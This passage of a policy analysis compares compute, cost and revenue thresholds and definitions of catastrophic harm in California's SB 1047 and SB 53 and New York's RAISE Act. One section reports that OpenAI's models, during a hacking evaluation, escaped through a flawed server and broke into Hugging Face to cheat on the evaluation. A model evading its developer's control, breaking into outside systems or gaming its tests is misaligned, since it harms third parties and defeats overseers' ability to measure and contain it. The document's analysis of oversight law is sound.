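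The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning would rarely have mattered at these prices. By the same calculation, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, and the hourly price would have to fall below 48 cents for the minimum to exclude anyone.

### What cheaper computing does to each test

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold in operations covers more companies, because more of them can afford to train at that scale, while a fixed threshold in dollars lets developers train larger models without being covered. Under SB 1047 a model had to meet both thresholds, so the one that was harder to reach always determined whether the law applied.

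The table assumes the same chip, performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Size above which SB 1047 applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | 2.88 × 10^26 |

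A faster chip at the same hourly price has the same effect as a price cut. The inflation adjustment would have raised the threshold further because it followed consumer prices, which usually rise, rather than the price of computing, which has fallen. At 3% annual inflation, the $100 million threshold would become $116 million after five years.

This change dismayed some of the bill's supporters. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, argued in June 2024 that the 10^26 test was effectively irrelevant, because the cost of 10^26 operations would probably drop below $100 million within the year. Coverage would now narrow over time, whereas under the earlier draft it would have widened as methods improved. The models left outside would become more capable because $100 million would buy more compute and each operation would achieve more.

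The agency could have raised the operations figure, but lowering it would have done little or nothing to reverse this. If the agency had cut the figure from 10^26 to 10^25 while chips cost $2 an hour, the smallest covered model would still have needed 7.2 × 10^25 operations, because that is what $100 million bought. At $1 an hour, the cut would have changed nothing. The Assembly committee wrote that if models trained with 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous, the Legislature might have to change the dollar figure.

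The two tests protected different groups of developers. Because no regulator could remove the dollar test, start-ups and universities could be sure of staying outside the law unless they spent an amount few of them could afford. The operations test mattered when computing was expensive. A developer that spent $110 million training a model with 7.9 × 10^25 operations, at $2 per chip-hour, would have stayed outside the law. The operations test also kept California in line with the federal order, which was still in force.

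How much the change to the definition weakened the bill depends on how quickly the leading developers increased their spending. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that training costs had risen dramatically even though computing had become cheaper, because developers' use of compute had grown faster than its price had fallen. thezvi accepted that the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and that the practical loss might be small. But important models are not always among the largest. Willison (2025) quoted a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, saying Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars and took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Had SB 1047 been in force, that model would have fallen below both its cost and compute thresholds.

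### What counted as a critical harm

The harm threshold combined a level of severity with a list of causes. "Critical harm" meant harm that a covered model, or a derivative of one, caused or materially enabled in one of these ways:

- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- a model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
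- a model acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- another grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not say how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", so lawyers would have had to argue over whether 20 deaths were enough. SB 53 later set a figure of 50, which mostly avoids that question. But SB 1047 counted the damage from a series of cyberattacks together. If an attacker had used a model against thirty power companies and caused $20 million of damage at each, the total would have passed the $500 million threshold. SB 53 counts only single incidents, so it could exclude the same campaign.

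The list of harms had odd gaps, and the Legislature fixed some of them. In the early drafts, a cyberattack or a crime by an autonomous model counted only if it caused $500 million in damage. One that killed hundreds of people but destroyed little property would have counted only if it qualified as a comparable harm, the last item on the list. The Future of Life Institute, an AI risk campaign group that supported the bill, told the Senate committee that the figure was too high. It argued that a developer could not realistically test whether a cyberattack would cause more than $500 million in damage, and that a model able to help attack critical infrastructure needed safeguards either way. The Legislature kept the $500 million figure but added mass casualties as an alternative test for both cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. It didn't adopt the institute's proposal to count property damage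 from biological and similar weapons, so an attack with such a weapon that contaminated a city centre for years but killed few people would still have had to qualify as a comparable harm.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had made no material contribution. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. The harm would still count even if the papers were public, because an ordinary person could not have found and combined them.

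### The duties and the penalties

Most of the bill's duties applied before any harm occurred. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted version of that protocol. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. From 2026, the developer also needed an outside audit every year.

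The bill prohibited using or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The $500 million figure helped define the kind of risk developers had to look for, and the prohibition could apply before any damage on that scale occurred. The bill also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, meaning an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the escape of a model's parameters. An incident could be reportable even if it caused no casualties.

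The threshold for civil penalties was even lower. After the August amendments, the Attorney General could seek them only if a developer's violation of its duties caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A single injury was enough if the violation caused it.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $14 million and $42 million for the $139 million model above. The first penalty would have been less than 3% of the $500 million damage figure in the definition of critical harm, and it would have been smaller for future models of the same size if computing became cheaper. Developers faced a larger financial risk from the Attorney General's power to seek damages, including punitive damages, and to ask a court to order them to stop. This liability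 helps explain why developers fought over the bill's definitions.

### The veto and the replies to it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but objected to the bill's reliance on cost and computing operations. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions.

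A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had already raised the point about smaller models in April, when it told the Senate committee that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, since small models could present greater risks than large ones. The draft at that time still had the performance clause, which would have covered at least some smaller models. The Legislature later dropped the clause, partly because critics feared it would cover them.

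Wiener's immediate response to the veto was mainly political. His office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called it a setback for oversight of massive corporations. He had given the Senate committee a better answer months earlier, arguing that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute. Safety tests on models trained with about 10^25 operations had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities yet, he said, and developers could not rule out such capabilities in the next, larger generation without testing for them. On this view, the 10^26 threshold set the point where developers had to start testing and was not a judgment about the safety of smaller models.

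thezvi attacked the proposal to regulate by use. If a developer builds a dangerous system without precautions, the state can restrict what people may do with it, but it has no practical way to enforce those restrictions on every user or on the system itself. For the harms in SB 1047 this is persuasive. A person trying to make a pathogen will not register as a high-risk user, and a model that escapes its developer's control has no approved setting. Rules on use make more sense for lending, hiring or medical advice, where a known organisation is responsible for the decision, but SB 1047 was not about those problems.

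### What the veto argument supports

If some small models are dangerous, that is a reason to cover them too, but it does not show that SB 1047 was wrong to cover large ones. To justify a veto, Newsom also had to argue that a partial law would make people careless about everything it didn't cover. This could happen, but he offered no evidence for it, and the Legislature could have passed further bills on smaller models.

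Lowering the general cutoff would be a poor remedy. At the prices used here, the 10^24 operations used to train the protein model ESM3 cost roughly $1.4 million, and Biden's threshold for biological models comes to about $140,000. A general cutoff at either level would cover many ordinary chatbots and academic projects, and Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation.

The argument is a much better reason to add triggers. The dropped performance clause would have helped with small general models that matched larger ones, but it relied on benchmarks of general performance. A specialised model of proteins or viruses might do badly on those benchmarks and still be dangerous in its own field. A separate cutoff for biological models, as in Biden's order, deals with that case more directly. Tests for particular dangerous capabilities could identify both kinds of model, but only after training,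 and SB 1047 imposed its first duties before training began.

Newsom's objection that the bill covered some models unnecessarily was stronger. After the Legislature removed the limited duty exemption, the bill required developers to pay for yearly audits and file statements of compliance even if their large models proved harmless. The agency could have raised the operations figure as evidence came in, which partly answers Newsom's demand for a law that keeps pace with the technology, but it could not have exempted an individual model. A procedure for contesting coverage, like the EU's, would have met the objection about unnecessary coverage without removing the size test.

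Newsom still saw a need for a law, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the cutoff of 10^26 operations and has no trigger for smaller, specialised models. Since he accepted the same cutoff in a law with far lighter duties, SB 1047's duties and liability probably mattered more to the veto than his criticism of the size test suggests.

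## California's SB 53: revenue, compute and a definition of catastrophic risk

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to write a plan for catastrophic risks, publish it and keep to it. It does not ban the release of dangerous models, create liability for catastrophes or use training cost as a threshold.

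### Compute first, then revenue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

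To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model. So a company that adapts someone else's frontier model with little compute, such as a law firm that fine-tunes one on its own documents, does not become a frontier developer. SB 53 therefore does not need the separate fine-tuning limits in SB 1047 and the EU guidelines.

The same condition leaves a gap when two companies train a model in turn. If one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes the parameters, and another trains it further with 5 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But on a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used more than 10^26 operations itself. Under the EU's guidelines, the second company would probably become the provider, because it added more than a third of the original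 compute.

A frontier developer counts as large, and has the heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under the same control. A research laboratory with no sales of its own therefore counts as large if it belongs to a technology company with revenue above that threshold. The revenue of a start-up's minority investor usually isn't counted, because the investor doesn't control the start-up.

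Using the previous year's revenue makes the test easy to apply but slow to reflect growth. A developer that earned $450 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 stays in the lower tier until the end of 2026, whatever it releases in the meantime.

### What each tier has to do

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
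| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Make no materially false statements | About catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk | Also about compliance with its own framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
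| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Civil penalty | None in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row matters most for smaller developers because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that hides a serious incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. This makes the lower tier close to voluntary, although a safety employee who suffers retaliation can still sue either kind of company, and the Attorney General might be able to use the state's general unfair competition law.

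The $1 million fine is also small for companies in the upper tier. It equals 0.2% of annual sales for a company just above the revenue cutoff. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of about $14 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $139 million to train.

### The bargaining of summer 2025

The bill changed substantially in its last two months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill with a single tier, in which anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" subject to every duty. The committee added a revenue cutoff of $100 million to avoid burdening small start-ups. By the committee's September analysis, the cutoff had risen to $500 million and the bill had two tiers.

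These changes did not all favour developers, as the table shows for companies that have already passed 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | Bill as of 8 July | With the committee's July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Light duties |
| $900 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

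Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained most from the higher cutoff. Companies below $100 million had been about to be fully exempt, but they ended up with light duties and no fine for breaching them.

The casualty figure fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, widening the definition of catastrophic risk. Nearly all the other changes narrowed the law. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these concessions and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped the annual outside audits, due to start in 2030, that the committee had added in July. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited the law to models above the compute cutoff, though the July bill had also covered large developers' smaller models.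 Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, linked the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The July bill would also have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but not to add poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier. If he thought such developers had become dangerous, he would have had to take a proposal to the Legislature. The final law replaced this power with a yearly report by the state's Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. The department may propose criteria based on capabilities as well as new numbers, and it must follow a federal definition where that is consistent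 with the law's purposes.

The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed which companies to cover among the design choices California faced. The loss of the Attorney General's power matters because a regulator could have changed the cutoff within months of new evidence, while a recommendation takes effect only after the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it.

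### The definition of catastrophic risk, phrase by phrase

Newsom's advisory group had recommended that legislators focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what society already accepts from older tools such as search engines. The committee's analysis applies that idea to the definition of catastrophic risk. A search engine can find papers on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide someone through making a pathogen, which used to take an expert. The definition therefore combines figures for the size of a harm with a short list of ways a model could bring it about.

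The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk", but the law defines neither adjective and gives no probability. A developer might estimate a one in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone kill a million people this year. That is an average of 100 deaths, but a court would have to decide whether so small a chance is material. Until a court does, developers make that judgment themselves in their frameworks.

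The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This wording covers more than public release. It includes a model that a company uses only internally, and one that thieves might copy from its servers. The compute cutoff is also part of the definition, because only a frontier model can pose a catastrophic risk under the main part of the law. The whistleblower chapter defines the term separately to cover any general-purpose model, so a safety employee of a frontier developer can also report risks from the company's smaller models.

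The model must "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the only cause, or even the main one.

The casualty test requires the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The committee's synopsis shortened this to "more than 50 deaths", which makes the test sound much harder to meet than it is. The law does not define a serious injury.

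The alternative test is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible property. Intangible property presumably includes data and trade secrets. A fall in share value does not count, so a minor breach cannot qualify because of stock market losses. The law does not specify whether income lost during a shutdown is a loss of property. The July bill had referred to "rights in money or property", which would have made it easier to argue that it is. The two tests are separate, so an event with 45 serious injuries and $900 million in damage meets neither.

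All of this must arise from a "single incident" in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

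In the weapons case, the model only has to help, so a person can be fully in charge, but cyberattacks and other crimes count only if nobody is meaningfully in charge. The definition therefore excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step, however much damage it does. The July bill would have covered this attack because it counted a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The change removed what may be the most common way for a model to contribute to a large attack, and was unrelated to the casualty or damage figures.

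The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. As under SB 1047, this exclusion probably would not cover instructions that a model assembles from scattered papers. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as military use, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

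### Three invented events

Only property damage counts toward the $1 billion figure, so a cyberattack that causes $1.2 billion in losses can still fall short. If $800 million of the total is destroyed equipment and data and the rest is a fall in the victim's share price, only the $800 million counts. If the full $1.2 billion is property damage, the attack meets the definition when an AI agent planned and carried it out by itself, but not when the agent took instructions from a hacker throughout.

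A thousand separate frauds might cost their victims $2 billion in total. Theft by false pretense is on the list, and the total is twice the damage figure. But the average fraud would cost $2 million, or 0.2% of that figure, so if each fraud is its own incident, none comes close to the figure. The July bill counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", wording that would have fitted a campaign run by one group or one agent well.

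A lawyer could still argue that the thousand frauds are one incident if a single agent escaped its developer's control and committed all of them over a weekend. The Act's instruction to construe it liberally supports this argument, but the drafting history weakens it because the Legislature removed broader wording.

A reasonable argument for the single-incident rule is that hundreds of millions of people use popular AI models, so the small harms connected with any of them might add up to $1 billion over a year. A threshold that every successful product exceeds would be useless. But the earlier wording, "scheme, or course of conduct", already excluded unrelated harms because it required something to connect them. The final wording is weakest where AI agents differ most from human criminals, which is that many copies of an agent can repeat the same act at almost no cost.

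In the third event, a pathogen released with expert help from a model injures 40 people. That is below the casualty threshold, even if every injury is serious. The event could still qualify through property damage, for example if contamination made more than $1 billion worth of buildings unusable. SB 1047 had no damage test for biological weapons, so SB 53 is broader here.

Catastrophic risk exists before anyone is hurt, so the 40 injuries do not determine what the developer should have planned for. If the model could foreseeably have helped someone release a pathogen that injures thousands, the developer had to address that possibility in its framework, even though this release injured far fewer.

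Whether the developer must report the release afterwards is less clear. A developer must report harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This could mean that the risk materialised when somebody released the pathogen, so the 40 injuries are reportable, or that a catastrophic risk materialises only when more than 50 people are hurt, so they are not. The first reading seems better because the purpose of reporting is to warn the state early, but the text supports either.

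### What the figures do to frameworks and reports

A large developer cannot test directly whether a model would cause more than 50 casualties. The law requires the developer's framework to describe the capability thresholds used to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so the developer turns the legal figures into tests of what the model can do. It might measure, for instance, how much a model helps a novice through the steps of growing a virus. No such test could distinguish a model that would help injure 60 people from one that would help injure 110, so lowering the threshold from 100 casualties to 50 probably had little effect on how developers prepare for biological attacks.

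The damage figure may matter more for cyberattacks, because their costs vary widely. A developer could decide that its model can cause $200 million of damage but not $1 billion, and leave the risk out of its framework. The Future of Life Institute's objection to SB 1047, that developers can't realistically test for a dollar amount, also applies to SB 53.

For incident reports, the casualty and damage figures are only part of the test. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

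| Incident | Least harm that makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters | One death or bodily injury |
| Developer loses control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion, on the stricter reading |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | No harm, but evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk |

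The July 2025 version of the bill counted the theft of a model's parameters as a reportable incident even if no one was injured, and it counted any loss of control that damaged money or property. The final law counts theft only if it leads to injury, and it no longer counts a loss of control that causes only financial or property damage. If a foreign intelligence service copied the parameters of the most dangerous model in the world, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California unless someone was hurt.

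The faster deadline has a similar weakness. A developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only once it has injured someone, so the warning will often come after the first casualty.

### The first year

In February 2026, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, had not yet released its official reporting system and offered contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define that word, so companies had to decide whether an engineer's first suspicion counts.

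The first large test of the definitions was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the attack happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models' hacking skills. The models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in an intermediary server, then broke into Hugging Face for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation. Hugging Face detected and stopped them.

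*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's view that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That view is easy to understand for most of the categories. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but press accounts mention no injuries and no damage close to $1 billion. The best argument for requiring a report would have been that the incident fell under the deception category because the models had subverted their developer's controls in a test meant to measure hacking, not disobedience. That argument would have required proof of deception and of a materially increased catastrophic risk.

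The July 2025 wording of SB 53 could well have covered the break-in, since any property damage at Hugging Face, perhaps even the cost of repairing its systems, would have made the loss of control reportable. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would have had a better chance of covering the break-in, since it required reports of events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But the state could have closed this gap without SB 1047 by keeping one phrase that legislators removed from SB 53 a few weeks before passing it.

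On 22 August, OpenAI itself proposed strengthening SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal describes the kind of act developers should look for, without a casualty or damage figure, and would have applied directly to the July break-in.

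The year's other dispute concerned OpenAI's published commitments rather than any harm. In May, the company published a framework under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself, then GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any of those tiers in the accompanying reports.

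OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. The Midas Project answered that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control. On the facts Forlini describes, OpenAI's position looks weak. If it made the promised assessments, the law required it to summarize them in its transparency reports, and if it didn't make them, it failed to follow its own framework. This assumes that each model passed 10^26 operations, because these duties apply only to frontier models. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, at $1 million each.

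Companies' duty to follow their own frameworks is the most enforceable part of SB 53, because proving a breach doesn't require counting casualties. The duty also gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, harmful manipulation doesn't match anything on the law's list of routes to catastrophe, so OpenAI could have left it out of a document written only for California. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules and only have to follow them.

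The case also supports an early criticism of the law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Here a nonprofit compared two sets of public documents, but it could not have done the same with the confidential summaries that companies send to the state about internal use, or with incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly reports starting in 2027.

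Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena in the autumn, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and quotes Bonta calling the break-in one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the state could act under general law on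 an event it had found too small to report under SB 53.

California has since started to add to the law. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that set rules for who may audit AI companies but do not require any company to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that he also convened experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Ziosi and colleagues advise California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, which under the present definitions would mean requiring reports before anyone is injured.

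The expert group is a more likely source of that change than the Department of Technology. The department's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. SB 53 doesn't adjust its dollar figures for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in 2036 would be worth about $740 million in 2026 money. The damage threshold will therefore slowly become easier to reach, while the 50-person threshold will stay the same until the Legislature changes it.

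## New York and Illinois: from compute spending to revenue

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, while California was still negotiating SB 53. The bill covered companies based on how much they had spent on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses annual revenue instead, as California does. Illinois adopted the revenue test in July 2026. A Michigan bill that uses spending has not passed.

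### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, the same two tests as in SB 1047. The definition also covered any model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The act placed duties only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

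Compute cost meant the final training run priced at average published US cloud rates when training began. Failed runs and earlier experiments therefore did not count, whereas SB 1047 had left this open.

Anyone who trained an undistilled frontier model had already spent more than $100 million on it, and so was a large developer. The $100 million total therefore mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A start-up that distilled a leading model for $8 million had a frontier model but no duties, and it would have needed 13 such projects to become a large developer.

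The law firm Cooley treats the $5 million figure as a minimum for any single frontier model, as an earlier New York State Senate print did. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that in the text that passed, the figure applies only to distilled models. The change made almost no difference to which companies the bill covered, because they still had to spend $100 million overall, but it relieved large developers of duties for their cheapest distilled models.

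The Act did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer and took over the duties.

### Critical harm in the original Act

"Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model's conduct. The model's conduct counted only if it occurred with no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

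This threshold required about twice as many casualties as California's, but in other ways it was easier to meet. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, losses of money counted as well as losses of property, and many more crimes qualified than the four that SB 53 lists. A thousand frauds of $2 million each, which probably fall outside SB 53, could have counted as critical harm if a model had committed them unsupervised.

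The Act set stricter conditions for harm that a person inflicted with a model's help. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer had to have had a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm. The earlier print had required only that the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The change could have excluded many weapons cases, because a developer can foresee that one of its millions of users might try to make a pathogen but could argue that an attack is not a *probable* consequence of releasing the model.

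Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, record its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The original Act also required large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Examples included the theft of a model's parameters, or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured. Without the rewrite, the Act would have taken effect in March 2026 and would probably have required OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face that July. California's officials considered the same attack too minor to report under SB 53.

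### The rewrite and the reasons for it

Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with California's wording, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amending act on 27 March 2026.

Hochul said the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists had also pressed for uniform state rules, arguing that they would give the industry certainty. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment as a step away from a patchwork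 of state policies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law and also called for federal legislation.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, said they had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Gounardes called it the strongest AI safety law in the country, which is defensible in comparison with SB 53 on deadlines and fines. But the final law is much weaker than the bill they had passed in June. It no longer bans unreasonably risky deployments, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones.

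The public case for the rewrite was mostly about uniformity, which is a reason to copy California's figures whether or not they are the best ones. Uniformity matters to companies that would otherwise have to run two compliance programmes, but it doesn't help decide whether spending or revenue is the better test.

### What the amended law contains

The amending act, as printed by the New York State Assembly, copies SB 53's definitions almost exactly, including its narrow list of critical safety incidents. It also keeps California's two tiers of duties, with fines only for large frontier developers.

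New York did go further than California in several respects:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California. The period starts once they know enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company can't wait until it is certain.
- Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each, three times California's maximum.
- Large frontier developers must file a statement of who owns them and share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which developers accept that the heavier duties apply to them.
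- The office can make rules, including rules that require additional reporting.

The office's power to make rules may prove the most useful of these. The statute sets the figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, so the office can only recommend new ones, in yearly reports that start in 2028. But it could perhaps require developers to report serious security failures that injure nobody, without waiting for the legislature. A company could challenge such a rule as an attempt to get around the statute's definition of an incident.

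The amended exemption for academic research covers only colleges and universities in New York State and Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. The revenue test makes this exemption more important than the old one. A large private university with a hospital may take in more than $500 million a year from fees and patients, so without an exemption, training a single frontier model would give it all the duties of a technology company.

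### What a revenue test changes

The rewrite removed the $100 million minimum cost from the definition of a frontier model, which brought more companies under the law. It also replaced the $100 million total spending threshold with one of $500 million in annual revenue, which reduced the duties of developers that spend heavily but have less revenue than that.

The table shows both effects for four invented developers. The figures are based on the same chip as the SB 1047 cost estimates, at $2 an hour for the first developer and $1 for the second.

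| Developer | RAISE Act as passed | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no sales that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $278 million | All duties | Light duties, no fines |
| Software company with $900 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $83 million | No duties | All duties |
| Start-up that distils another company's frontier model for $8 million | No duties | No duties |
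| Company with $3 billion in revenue that trains a frontier model for $200 million and distils it for $8 million | All duties for both models | All duties for the larger model only |

The start-up with no sales would have needed a safety protocol under the original Act before releasing its model or using it internally for anything beyond development and testing. Under the amended law, it can release the model with a short report on matters such as languages and intended uses. If it does so in March 2027 and earns $700 million by the end of the year, the heavier duties start in January 2028, about ten months after the release.

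Some developers would never reach the revenue threshold. A laboratory that gives its models away may have very little revenue, yet anyone can download the parameters and remove the safeguards. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research has no sales from it, but thieves could steal the model or it could escape the laboratory's control. In both cases the danger begins once the model is built, so spending on training is a better guide to it than sales.

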